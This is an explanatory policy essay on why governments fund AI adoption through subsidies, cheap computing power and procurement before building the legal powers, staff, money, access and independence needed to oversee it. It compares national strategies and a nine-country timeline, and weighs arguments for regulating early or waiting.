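# Why governments promote AI adoption before building the capacity to oversee it

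## What are promotion, oversight and oversight capacity?

Governments both promote and oversee artificial intelligence (AI). They promote it because they expect its spread to make companies more productive and improve public services. They oversee it because the same systems can discriminate against people, expose private records or help a criminal break into a network. Promotion and oversight need different laws, staff and budgets, and a government can start with either. The order is promotion-first when a government funds and launches its promotion before it has the means to oversee the result.

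Governments have less time to write purchasing rules and set up oversight, partly because AI has become cheap. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) notes that the price of querying a model of fixed quality fell more than 280-fold between late 2022 and late 2024. As a result, many more organisations can afford capable systems.

### Adoption promotion

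Adoption promotion is government action to spread the use or production of AI. Governments use subsidies, cheap computing power, their own purchases, numerical targets and looser rules, often several at once.

A subsidy can take the form of tax relief. For the assessment years 2027 and 2028, a business in Singapore can deduct 400% of the first S$50,000 it spends each year on adopting AI, according to *Enterprise Innovation Scheme (EIS)*, guidance from the national tax authority, IRAS. A firm that spends the full S$50,000 lowers its taxable income by S$200,000.

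India's government offers computing power. Developing an AI model takes large numbers of specialised chips, called GPUs, which few universities or young companies can afford to buy. Under a five-year programme approved in March 2024, researchers and start-ups can rent time on more than 38,000 GPUs for ₹65 an hour. The Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) puts that at nearly a third of the average world price.

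Governments spread AI through the civil service by buying it. In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's purchasing agency, announced an agreement with OpenAI. Public bodies from federal agencies to local and tribal governments get half off the usage price of ChatGPT models for 27 months, with no minimum order. Earlier agreements like this had already widened access to AI tools for about 3.5 million federal employees.

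An adoption target costs nothing by itself, but it gives officials a number to reach. In its August 2025 "AI Plus" guideline, China's cabinet called for the penetration rate of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to China Daily's *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025).

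A single policy can involve both promotion and oversight. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence*, a study of AI in the public sector, lists procurement among the "enablers" of AI and puts rules, transparency and oversight under a separate heading, "guardrails". But governments can attach conditions to what they buy. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese requirement that text- or image-generating AI go through verification before release and again after a major update, which applies only to companies that sell to the government. Buying the software is promotion, and enforcing the conditions is oversight, even if the same office does both.

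### Oversight, and who does it

Oversight means checking AI developers and users on the public's behalf and being able to make them change what they do. A public body that can test products but not order repairs, or order repairs but not find out what is wrong, does only half of this. A company's checks on itself count only if somebody outside can verify them. Self-checking is nevertheless the usual arrangement. Schwab and colleagues collected 136 provisions on testing general-purpose AI from laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because they let companies choose. Only six of the 136 are in binding law.

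Several kinds of public body share the work. A ministry makes policy, drafts laws and strategies, and funds programmes, so most of the promotion above starts in a ministry or an agency that answers to one. A regulator applies the law to particular companies by investigating them, ordering corrections and, if the law allows, imposing fines or taking products off the market. Regulators that deal with AI usually regulated something else first. Britain has at least thirteen regulators with some responsibility for AI, but none devoted to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*.

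The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires every member state to name two types of national competent authority. Market surveillance authorities take action against AI systems that break the rules. Notifying authorities approve and monitor the organisations that test and certify certain products before sale.

A standards body writes down good practice, such as what evidence a developer should keep or how to look for risks. The US standards agency, NIST, maintains an AI Risk Management Framework, which companies are free to ignore. Prabhakar and colleagues warn against confusing a rule's detail with its legal force, since voluntary guidance can be more detailed than a statute and still carry no penalty.

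An AI testing institute runs experiments on models to learn what they can do and whether their safeguards work. The best known is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in 2023. It tests models but does not regulate them. Its American counterpart, CAISSI, is part of the Commerce Department and was previously called the US AI Safety Institute and CAISI.

These institutes work mostly on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, which a handful of developers make. The AI Act uses "general-purpose" for models that can do many different tasks competently and that other companies can build into their own products. "Frontier" has no fixed boundary, because the best models of one year are ordinary a few years later, but lawmakers sometimes need a numerical threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets it at 10²⁶ computing operations in training.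 Schwab and colleagues estimate that Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada fall short of that threshold, though both are serious developers.

Frontier models are treated separately because a model acquires its dangerous abilities in training. Every product built on the model inherits them, so an inspector who examines one product may never notice them. In the EU, national authorities therefore oversee AI systems, meaning finished products and uses, while the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models for the whole Union.

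### The five parts of oversight capacity

Oversight capacity consists of the legal powers, skilled staff, money, access to information and systems, and independence that a public body needs to oversee AI. Political scientists have long distinguished the authority a state holds on paper from its practical ability to use it. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to software in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, noting that a regulator can order a company to be transparent and still be unable to tell whether the company has complied.

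A made-up case illustrates the five parts. A software company sells a tool that reads job applications and ranks the applicants, and promises in its brochure that the tool treats women and men fairly. The AI Act lists hiring as a sensitive use and classes systems for such uses as high-risk. An official at a national regulator wants to know whether the company's promise is true.

The official first needs the legal power to demand records from the vendor and the employers who use the tool, and to order a correction if the promise turns out to be false. Some information will arrive without a request. From 2 December 2027, certain users of high-risk systems must assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using them, and must send the results to the market surveillance authority (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If the employer is among them, the official begins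 with a form that the employer filled in itself.

The official also needs access to the tool and its records, because the vendor's paperwork describes only how the tool should work. The official must be able to run it on test applications and see real results, including each applicant's sex, score and eventual outcome. Employers may hold some of those records and the vendor others, and perhaps neither has kept them in a usable form.

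Overseers also need staff who can interpret the numbers. Suppose that 500 men and 500 women apply, and the tool puts forward 175 of the men (35%) and 100 of the women (20%), which looks like discrimination. The vendor answers that the tool put forward 80% of the qualified applicants and 5% of the unqualified ones in each group. Both sets of figures can be correct. If 200 of the men and 100 of the women count as qualified, the tool puts forward 160 qualified and 15 unqualified men, and 80 qualified and 20 unqualified women, which gives the same totals.

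Whether the tool is fair depends on who decided which applicants were qualified. If the vendor took that judgement from the employer's past hiring, and the employer used to favour men, the tool has learned the old preference and the 80% figure hides it. Someone without training in statistics might stop at the first percentage, or accept the vendor's reply. The rules may not settle the argument either. The great majority of the testing provisions for general-purpose AI that Schwab and colleagues examined name a kind of test but do not specify what counts as failing it.

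All this takes money for specialists' salaries, computing time and possibly a court case against a company with more lawyers. The regulator's budget also limits how many such inquiries it can run, and one careful investigation does little about hundreds of employers with similar software. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a study of rules against disinformation, suggests that where shortages of capacity are visible, they affect the scale, speed and consistency of enforcement, though its dataset has no systematic figures on regulators' staff or budgets. Computer Weekly reported that British regulators similarly told a parliamentary committee in February 2026 that legal powers alone would not deal with the harms of AI.

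Independence is harder to observe than the rest. The official has to be free to publish an unwelcome answer, even when the government has bought the tool or paid employers to adopt it. According to a guide to the AI Act by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, the law requires national authorities to work independently and impartially and to have adequate resources. That requirement still left Hungary's government room to make the Minister for Enterprise Development its market surveillance authority, as the institute's list of appointments shows. The appointment doesn't determine how any particular case will go, but a minister with that title has reasons to want the hiring tool to pass.

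### Rules and capacity are separate things

A government can pass a law without hiring anyone to apply it, or hire experts who have no law to apply, so there are four combinations of rules and capacity. The table gives a real case of each. A country can fall in different cells for different tasks, so each entry names the task.

| | Little or no capacity | Some capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding rules** | EU states that had named no authority by June 2026, for high-risk AI systems | The European Commission's AI Office, for general-purpose models |
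| **No binding rules** | Peru and South Africa, for testing general-purpose models | AISI, for testing frontier models |

A reader who looked only at the laws would miss the situation in the top left cell. The AI Act applies in those states, and companies there have the same duties as companies in Denmark or Italy, but the states have not yet named the public body that should check compliance. Even a named authority may lack the staff or money to investigate a hiring tool.

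AISI has the opposite problem. It has expert testers, but it examines the models that companies choose to submit, has no statutory mandate and cannot compel changes. Of the eleven jurisdictions with a testing body in the survey by Schwab and colleagues, only the EU has one that can act on its findings. Several governments, including the British and Japanese, built capacity first and put off imposing obligations. Testing without enforcement powers is still useful because developers may fix the faults that testers find, though they can also choose not to.

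The AI Office only narrowly belongs in the top right cell. Its powers to demand access to frontier models began on 2 August 2026, and days earlier its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By November the Commission was using its position to ask OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US developers, about safety incidents. That month, Uuk reports, three civil society groups urged EU leaders in an open letter to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about their own models.

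Schwab and colleagues found no provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI, and no testing institute, in Peru or South Africa. Both countries may have other regulators with some authority over AI products, but the cell does not cover those regulators.

### Promotion-first is an order in time

A country is promotion-first if a promotion programme was funded and running before any public body had enough of all five parts of oversight capacity to oversee what the programme spread. The date when parliament passed a law is a poor substitute for the date when a body had that capacity. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* proposes better measures for its own field, including the date when a dedicated enforcement unit was created, its staffing and funding, and its published results.

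The term does not mean that the order is wrong. A government that rents cheap chips to university researchers two years before it hires its first AI inspector may have put nobody at risk, and the researchers may later become inspectors. A government that pays employers to adopt hiring tools while nobody can check them takes a bigger risk, because rejected applicants seldom learn why they were rejected and so cannot report problems. Waiting can also do harm. Engin and colleagues, who are concerned about weak regulators, point out that a state also fails the public when it declines to use a system that would have served people better.

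## Do governments really promote AI first?

A national AI strategy is an official list of what a government intends to do about AI. Researchers have compared many of these documents, so the strategies are the easiest place to look for a preference for promotion. But they only record plans, so showing that promotion came first also requires knowing when it began and when somebody could first check the results.

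### What the strategies contain

Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster (2022), in *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence*, studied the AI strategies that 22 countries and the EU had adopted by the end of 2020. With trained assistants, they identified every policy measure in each document by hand, 1,829 in all, or about 80 per strategy. They sorted the measures by the tool the government planned to use, such as a grant, a law, a new institution or an information campaign.

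Financial tools were by far the most common, appearing 941 times. Of these, 816 were direct public investments, for instance in AI infrastructure or in education and health programmes. Laws and other binding rules appeared 158 times. The average strategy had about 41 financial tools and seven binding rules. Some of the binding rules were unrelated to oversight, such as immigration laws meant to attract skilled workers.

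Counting measures gives a small grant the same weight as a sweeping law, and Djeffal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure which tools came with more resources or commitment. Some of their figures are also favorable to the governments. Of the 1,829 measures, 400 referred to the responsible development of AI, and 311 of those included specific steps. The other 89 only raised a concern for politicians to deal with later.

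Djeffal and colleagues' main conclusion goes against the idea that governments choose promotion over regulation. They scored each strategy from 0 to 1 on how closely it matched four ideal types of state. An entrepreneurial state invests in the technology, a regulatory state controls its risks by law, a market-oriented state stands back, and a fourth type leaves industry to regulate itself. Thirteen strategies scored above 0.5 for the entrepreneurial type and thirteen for the regulatory type, with ten on both lists. Djeffal and colleagues say that a majority of governments were willing to do both, although ten out of 23 is less than half. The regulatory label is also relative, because it went to strategies with more laws, institutions and monitoring than average, and the average strategy had few laws.

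The scores were a poor guide to what governments did next. Indonesia's strategy matched the regulatory type most closely, at 0.90, but Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, report that the AI Ethics Council it called for still did not exist in April 2026. The EU scored only 0.51 on the regulatory scale, which Djeffal and colleagues call an unstable match, but it went on to pass the world's first comprehensive AI law.

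More recent strategies vary more than a simple preference for growth would predict. Antoine and Chalmers compared the latest strategies of 56 countries in *How countries write their AI futures* (LSE Business Review, May 2026). They scored each text on eight themes, including ethics, regulation, growth and public services, using a method that compares meaning instead of counting keywords. They then grouped countries with similar profiles.

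The largest group of AI strategies balances its themes but leans towards ethics and regulation, and includes those of Germany, France, Canada and South Korea. The United States and Britain are in a growth-oriented group with Brazil, Bangladesh and Sweden. China, India and Japan are in a third group, which gives weight to the economy and public services but little to ethics or rules. So the United States and Britain, the governments most often criticized for promoting AI first, do write growth-oriented strategies, but many others do not.

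A country's laws may not match the wording of its policy documents. Italy is in the growth-oriented group, yet in September 2025 it became the first EU member state to pass a national AI law. Antoine and Chalmers caution that a country's place depends on which document is used to represent it. They placed the United States using its AI Action Plan of July 2025, and say that the legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put it elsewhere.

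Strategies have spread to poorer countries. More than half of those adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics on AI. The report cautions that its list of strategies shows "policy intent rather than actual progress", because it records what governments published and not whether they carried it out.

### Nine governments by date

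The table below covers seven large economies (counting the EU as one) and two lower-income countries, Rwanda and Ghana. For each, it lists an early large programme to promote AI, with its date and its funding or scale, and the first body or duty specific to AI, with its date. Most of the dates come from Prabhakar and colleagues, whose survey of policies runs to 15 August 2026. The American and British spending figures come from Stanford HAI, the counts of measures from Djeffal and colleagues, and the Rwandan and Ghanaian entries from Chowdhury and Das.

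| Government | Early large promotion programme | First AI-specific oversight body or duty | Its powers and money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI contracts worth up to about $1.1bn by the end of 2023; AI Opportunities Action Plan, January 2025 | AISI, 2023 | Public funding, no statutory powers |
| US | $9.7bn in AI grants and contracts by the end of 2022; AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Reporting duty for developers of advanced models, 2023 | Duty revoked in January 2025; the Commerce Department's testing centre cannot compel changes |
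| EU | Shared supercomputers from 2018; InvestAI, 2025, with a target of €200bn in public and private money | AI Act, in force from August 2024 | Binding, with fines; AI Office powers over general-purpose models from August 2026 |
| Japan | Strategy with 164 measures by 2020, with public investment prominent | Government testing institute, 2024; AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Can request information and publicise non-compliance; no fines |
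| South Korea | Strategy with 114 measures by 2020; plan for more than 260,000 GPUs, 2025 | AI Basic Act, in force from January 2026 | Binding, but the government has delayed fines |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, March 2024, with more than 38,000 GPUs by March 2026 | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | Voluntary; the guidelines propose a safety institute |
| China | National plan of 2017 with 219 measures; "AI Plus", August 2025 | Algorithm-filing and synthetic-content rules, 2022 | Binding, enforced by the existing internet regulator |
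| Rwanda | National AI Policy, April 2023: $76.5m needed, $1.2m raised that year | Responsible AI Office, promised in the policy | Not open by April 2026 |
| Ghana | National AI Strategy, launched October 2023, cabinet approval February 2026 | Responsible AI Office, promised in the strategy | Did not exist in April 2026 |

In most rows of the table, governments promoted AI before they built the capacity to oversee it. The gap is hardest to judge in Britain, which set up a testing body before its main adoption plan.

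### Britain's missing bill

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised in its manifesto to ensure the safe development of the most powerful AI models, but by early December 2026 it had not introduced a bill. It moved much faster to promote AI, publishing the AI Opportunities Action Plan on 13 January 2025 and accepting all 50 of its recommendations. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the plan covers computing power, access to data, talent and government use of AI, and creates no general AI law.

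Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, told Parliament in oral evidence in October 2025 that the action plan described significant ambitions for adoption but offered little on reducing risks (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2025). The public consultation on the promised bill had reportedly slipped into 2026. Birtwistle expected the bill to be narrow, because the government had described its scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and a law of that kind would do little about systems like ChatGPT.

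Ministers have since given several reasons for not legislating. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at Labour's 2026 conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people), and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer who thought this overstated the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual result is a civil claim from the owners. Narayan's argument also covers only models built in Britain, while British firms and public bodies mostly use models built abroad.

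Prime Minister Andy Burnham preferred to start with international agreement. On 30 November 2026 he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wanted common standards through its 2027 presidency of the G20 before any dedicated law at home. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, added a commercial reason, telling the BBC that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it passed its own law (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*, 2026).

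Some evidence on access gives Reynolds limited support. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) argues against regulation by citing research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which compared model releases in Britain and the EU with those in the United States. Developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Britain had delays even though it had no AI law. The extra four percentage points in the EU could be due to the AI Act or to the EU's stricter rules on data and competition.

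The government has sought some new powers. On 12 October 2026 it announced a package of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A week later it proposed an amendment to a cyber security bill. Smith, who opposes the amendment, writes that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, order tests and impose sanctions. It could cover a developer if, say, an energy company relied on the developer's model. The details depend on secondary legislation and a consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. If Parliament and ministers complete those steps, Britain will have powers over frontier developers without passing the separate bill it promised, but only where cyber security is at stake.

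### The United States, Japan, South Korea and India

By the end of 2022, US federal agencies had awarded $9.7 billion in AI grants and contracts. In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers of advanced models to report to the government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A new order then required agencies to suspend or rescind any action under the old one that conflicted with American leadership in AI. The AI Action Plan followed in July, with more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure, government adoption and international policy. Binding rules now come mainly from agencies using powers they already had and from the states, whose laws the administration has tried to limit.

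A count of AI regulations can be a misleading measure of oversight because it can include measures that promote AI. Stanford HAI counted 58 federal AI-related regulations in 2025, up from one in 2016. But its count includes executive orders, and 28 of the 58 came from the president's office. That year's orders included one to promote exports of American AI and another to bring AI into schools. American policy was moving away from oversight, despite the higher total.

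Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect on 1 September 2025 and gives a legal basis to national planning and research support. The government can ask companies for information, issue guidance and publicise non-compliance, but it cannot fine anyone under the act. This is consistent with Japan's earlier strategy, which scored 0.79 for closeness to the entrepreneurial state and 0.30 for closeness to the regulatory state. Publicising non-compliance may work better in Japan than elsewhere because large firms there depend heavily on their standing with ministries, but a foreign developer with little business in the country has less to lose.

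South Korea's AI Basic Act both supports the AI industry and sets duties for two groups of systems. "High-impact" AI covers uses with serious consequences for people in listed fields, and "high-performance" AI covers very large models, defined partly by a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Companies must also disclose certain AI-generated content, and some foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. But government support came more than five years before these duties began. Djeffal and colleagues found 114 measures in the strategy the government had adopted by 2020, with public investment especially prominent.

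The gap between promotion and oversight is clearest in India. It published a national AI strategy in 2018 and in March 2024 approved the IndiaAI Mission, which subsidises computing power. The AI Governance Guidelines came 20 months later. They recommend light-touch regulation, a database of AI incidents and a safety institute, but impose no duties. That same month, the government issued rules to implement its 2023 data protection law, but the main duties apply in phases. A start-up that rented subsidised chips in 2024 could therefore have trained, released and replaced a model before the guidelines came out.

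### Where the rules came earlier

The EU and China both had binding AI rules before their largest adoption drives. They are the best evidence against the claim that governments generally promote AI first, although neither is a clear case of putting oversight first.

The AI Act took three years to make and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on certain practices applied from February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. InvestAI, with its €200 billion target, began in 2025. The Commission's Apply AI Strategy, a plan to speed up adoption in key industries, followed in October of that year.

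But the EU passed the law well before it was ready to enforce it. Member states had until August 2025 to name the bodies responsible, and Chowdhury and Das count only eight of the 27 that had formally done so. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models a year after those rules took effect, and the EU has since postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems. So the adoption programme was running before anybody was ready to check products such as hiring software.

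Whether China promoted AI before regulating it depends on where one starts, because its industrial policy came before its rules, and its rules came before its mass adoption campaign. Its 2017 national plan had 219 measures, more than any other strategy in Djeffal and colleagues' sample. From March 2022, the government required online services with influence over public opinion to file details of their recommendation algorithms with the internet regulator. Rules on synthetic media followed the same year. Rules on generative AI followed in 2023, covering training data, security assessments, user protection and content. The AI Plus campaign began only in August 2025.

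China could move quickly because it already had a strong internet regulator. But that background also limits the rules, which were written for services that the public uses, with political content as a central concern. AI Plus spreads AI into factories, hospitals and offices, where a rule about chatbots' answers does little to prevent harm from a faulty inspection system. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law added some AI provisions in January 2026, but China still had no general AI law by August. Prabhakar and colleagues add that the government publishes more enforcement information for some sectors than others, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge its capacity to enforce the rules. The regulator also answers to the same leadership that set the adoption targets, so it lacks the independence necessary for oversight.

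### Countries that can fund neither

Neither Rwanda nor Ghana got far with its plans to promote or oversee AI. Rwanda's AI policy was estimated to cost $76.5 million over five years, but as of 2023 the government had raised $1.2 million, less than 2%. Chowdhury and Das, both former civil servants in Bangladesh, praise the policy for focusing on a few problems such as healthcare access and farm productivity. They also point out that internet access rose from 26% of the population in 2020 to 62% in 2024. Investment in networks therefore moved faster than both the AI programme and the office meant to supervise it.

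AI can spread widely even when a government has no money to promote it, because private firms and the government's own police adopt it. Okoro, Mackenzie and Radeljić (2026), in *Governance and Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Developing Countries*, describe how Nigerian finance companies adopted automated credit scoring with little oversight, sometimes shutting low-income people out of credit. Nigeria's AI policy sets no deadlines or binding duties. The 27 Nigerian lawyers whom Okoro and colleagues questioned in 2024 had little confidence that public institutions could manage the technology. About 400 had been invited, so those who answered were probably the most interested in the subject.

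Indonesia's government began using facial recognition for law enforcement without a legal framework, according to Chowdhury and Das. They worry about almost the opposite problem in Bangladesh, where the draft policy proposes seven regulatory bodies and compulsory impact assessments, but they expect the planned data authority to start with about a dozen officials, most with no background in machine learning. They think this could itself cause harm, because citizens would believe in a protection that does not exist.

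### Oversight that does not carry the AI label

A table of AI-specific bodies undercounts oversight because older regulators already cover some uses of AI. A medical device that uses AI must still satisfy the medicines regulator, and a bank that uses AI must still obey data protection law. Authorities and courts can act without an AI regulator. In 2024 Nigerian authorities fined a large commercial bank hundreds of thousands of dollars under the country's data protection act. Kenya's High Court suspended Huduma Namba, a biometric identity scheme that the government had launched before it had strong data protection law.

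Britain relies on this approach more openly than most countries. A 2023 government paper asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety and fairness, within their current powers. Birtwistle told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the result was regulation "only incidentally and not well". Medicine was the good example, because developers have to show that a product is safe before anyone can use it. Recruitment had no regulator of its own, nor did tax and benefits administration, and school regulators had no explicit responsibility for classroom technology. At the same hearing, Sarah Kiden of the University of Southampton added that the regulators lacked the skills to do the job.

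The action plan aims to make the state a bigger user of AI, yet no regulator covers the state's decisions on tax and benefits. The Data (Use and Access) Act also made it easier to take automated decisions without people's consent, Birtwistle said. Existing regulators weaken the claim that Britain promoted AI with no oversight, but they leave gaps where the government is pushing adoption hardest.

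### How far spending figures can be compared

One way to answer this question would be to compare budgets. Stanford HAI estimates that the United States put about $20.4 billion into AI between 2013 and 2024, and that European countries, including Britain, committed about $3.7 billion. The two figures measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable.

The American total includes $15.9 billion in research grants, but the European total leaves grants out because Europe has no systematic data on them. Without grants, the American figure falls to about $4.6 billion, only a quarter more than the European one. Even that comparison is unreliable, because the American figure records money that agencies committed in transactions, while many European entries are the maximum value of long-term agreements, under which a government may buy much less. Stanford HAI presents the two separately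 for this reason.

Not all of this money goes to promoting AI. The Department of Defense accounted for 73% of the American contracts, some of them for systems that no civilian regulator would inspect. The National Science Foundation and the health department award most of the grants, and a grant to study bias in medical software would count the same as one to sell it. The AI Index does not separate money for spreading AI from money for checking it, so nobody can calculate their ratio from these figures.

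Announcements are even harder to compare. InvestAI's €200 billion is a target that includes private money, India's support is cheap access to chips, and Rwanda's $76.5 million is an estimate of what the government would need. It is safest to compare spending within one country over time. American awards rose from about $0.8 billion in 2019 to $5.9 billion in 2024, so promotion funding was already growing before the first federal duty on advanced models in 2023.

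### How general the pattern is

None of the nine governments in the table had a body with all five parts of oversight capacity before they began to promote AI. By this strict test, seven put promotion first, and Rwanda and Ghana would have done so if they had found the money. But hardly any government could pass the test for any new technology, because regulators seldom hire experts in products that do not exist yet.

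It is more useful to ask whether binding AI rules were in force before the largest push for adoption. The EU and China meet that test. South Korea comes close, since it passed its law in the same year it announced its plan for 260,000 chips, but the law's duties took effect later. Britain, the United States, Japan and India do not meet it. Of these four, Britain and Japan set up testing institutes before their main adoption laws or plans, India has so far proposed one in its guidelines, and the United States kept its testing centre but dropped the reporting duty.

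Nine cases cannot show how common this pattern is worldwide. Prabhakar and colleagues chose their eight jurisdictions for contrast and warn that the set is not representative. Djeffal and colleagues drew theirs from members of the EU, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the G20. The evidence supports the narrower claim that in the large economies promotion usually started first, and that having a law did not mean anybody was ready to enforce it. The length of the gap between promotion and oversight depends on the product. In Britain, medical software has had a regulator from the start, but a job applicant rejected by a ranking tool has no recruitment regulator to turn to. The AI bill that ministers have delayed for more than two years would probably not create one.

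## What is the case for promoting first?

Some of the reasons governments have for promoting AI before they can oversee it are good. Early rules may turn out to be wrong. Officials may need to use AI before they can judge it. Delay slows growth, and a cautious country may lose ground to its rivals. But most of these are reasons to postpone binding rules, and a government can do that while still acquiring the staff, money and information it would need to write them later.

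### Early rules can be the wrong rules

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what he called the dilemma of control. A society can change a technology while it is new, but does not yet know which changes are needed to avoid harm. By the time it knows, "control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996) analyses this passage in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution they would cause. The pollution is now obvious, but change is hard because so much else depends on cars.

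Some AI rules have already aged badly. On 25 November 2022, China's internet regulator published rules on "deep synthesis", its term for synthetic media. Five days later OpenAI released ChatGPT. *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) describes how both the content and the vocabulary of the rules soon looked out of date, and the regulator brought in new ones on generative AI the following August. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes a similar problem with a US law on home taping, the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

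In *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) uses an idea from finance to defend delaying regulation. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later. A government that delays a rule keeps a similar option, which is valuable because the government may know more by the time it decides.

A made-up example shows what the option's value depends on. Suppose a new AI product has an even chance of being harmful. If it is harmful and unrestricted, it will do 100 units of damage, 20 in the first two years and 80 afterwards. A rule that prevents the damage costs industry 40. Passing the rule today therefore costs 40, and never passing it costs 50 on average. Suppose instead that the government waits two years and spends 2 on a team that finds out whether the product is harmful. Half the time the product is harmless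 and needs no rule. The other half, it does 20 of damage before the government passes the rule, which then costs 40. Waiting therefore costs 32 on average, including the 2 for the team, which is less than either alternative.

Without the team, the government learns nothing while it waits. After two years it has suffered 10 of damage on average and still has to guess. The total comes to 50 whether it then passes the rule or does nothing, so it would have done better to pass the rule on the first day. Real governments always learn something, because journalists, courts and academics also discover harms. But waiting helps only to the extent that somebody is gathering information.

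Winter and Bullock reach much the same view. They oppose detailed rules for now but want governments to spend heavily on capacity immediately, because it takes years to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and design lawful powers. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) lists measures that he thinks would hinder innovation very little, including reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers and easier hiring of technical staff. Detecting existential risks requires people with access to the models, and even Rinehart, who wants lawmakers to wait, writes that detection matters more than prevention for these risks.

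Building the government's capacity to oversee AI also has critics. Bullock concedes that a libertarian may fear agencies will use that capacity on problems that don't exist. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) also acknowledges the risk of abuse, but says capacity is probably fundamental to any regime that has to keep up with changing AI.

Croy asks how much oversight capacity a government should build. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought his dilemma could be solved. He advised preferring decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. Croy objects that this flexibility is expensive, and that a government that cannot predict harms cannot tell how much to spend on it. In 1908, for example, nobody could monitor air pollution or knew what monitoring it would be worth. Croy concludes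 that control requires at least some ability to predict, and that for most technologies, our knowledge lies somewhere between ignorance and certainty.

AI products vary in how familiar their harms are. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson reviews forty years of environmental and safety regulation in rich countries and finds that regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way. Hiring software that ranks women below men is a new product, but regulators already know that this kind of discrimination is harmful. A frontier model may have abilities that its own developers have not discovered, so a detailed law about it is more likely to address the wrong risks. On this reasoning, Britain has its priorities backwards, because its promised bill would cover "tomorrow's models" but not recruitment.

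### Officials learn by using AI

Some supporters of adoption argue that governments will understand AI better once they use it. Quattrucci, in *Governments should focus on AI adoption, not just regulation*, wants governments to be their own customers. He points out that enthusiastic civil servants already try out AI at their own risk, without clear guidelines, so the choice is partly between use that managers can see and use that they can't. Quattrucci used to work for Amazon Web Services, which sells computing to governments, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. It also draws support from a point made by Neuillé, who is worried about weak oversight. Governments helped to fund and shape the early internet, whereas private companies have built almost all of modern AI, so public bodies have less inside knowledge of it.

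Quattrucci's evidence is about training. GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, created an introductory course on data and AI that 60% of its workforce completed. That rate is impressive for a staff course, but it does not show that anyone who took the course could find a fault in a supplier's model.

Using a tool and checking it are different skills. A recruiter who uses ranking software every day learns how to set it up and notices when it recommends a hopeless candidate, but seldom hears about the good applicants it rejected. An inspector has to look at thousands of those cases. Medicine has the same problem. The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* (2026), a paper from an organisation that advises governments on reform, mentions a pneumonia-detection model trained on data from a single hospital. It was 20% less accurate on patients from other health systems because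 it had learned features of the hospital as well as the disease. A doctor using the model in one of those systems might notice a few odd results, but measuring the drop in accuracy requires comparing the model's answers with patients' real diagnoses across several hospitals.

A government can therefore learn to oversee AI by using it, if it records errors, compares results with outcomes and writes access to the data into the contract. The institute favours rapid adoption and warns poorer countries against regulating technologies that nobody has deployed there yet. But it also tells them to build assurance systems alongside adoption, and to use the resulting evidence on performance and risk when deciding whether to expand or withdraw a system.

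An agency that has rebuilt its work around one supplier's model also loses some independence. It will know the model well, but it will have reasons to keep quiet about the model's faults. A convincing example of learning by use would be a department that found a serious fault in its own system, made the supplier fix it, and told the regulator what it had learned.

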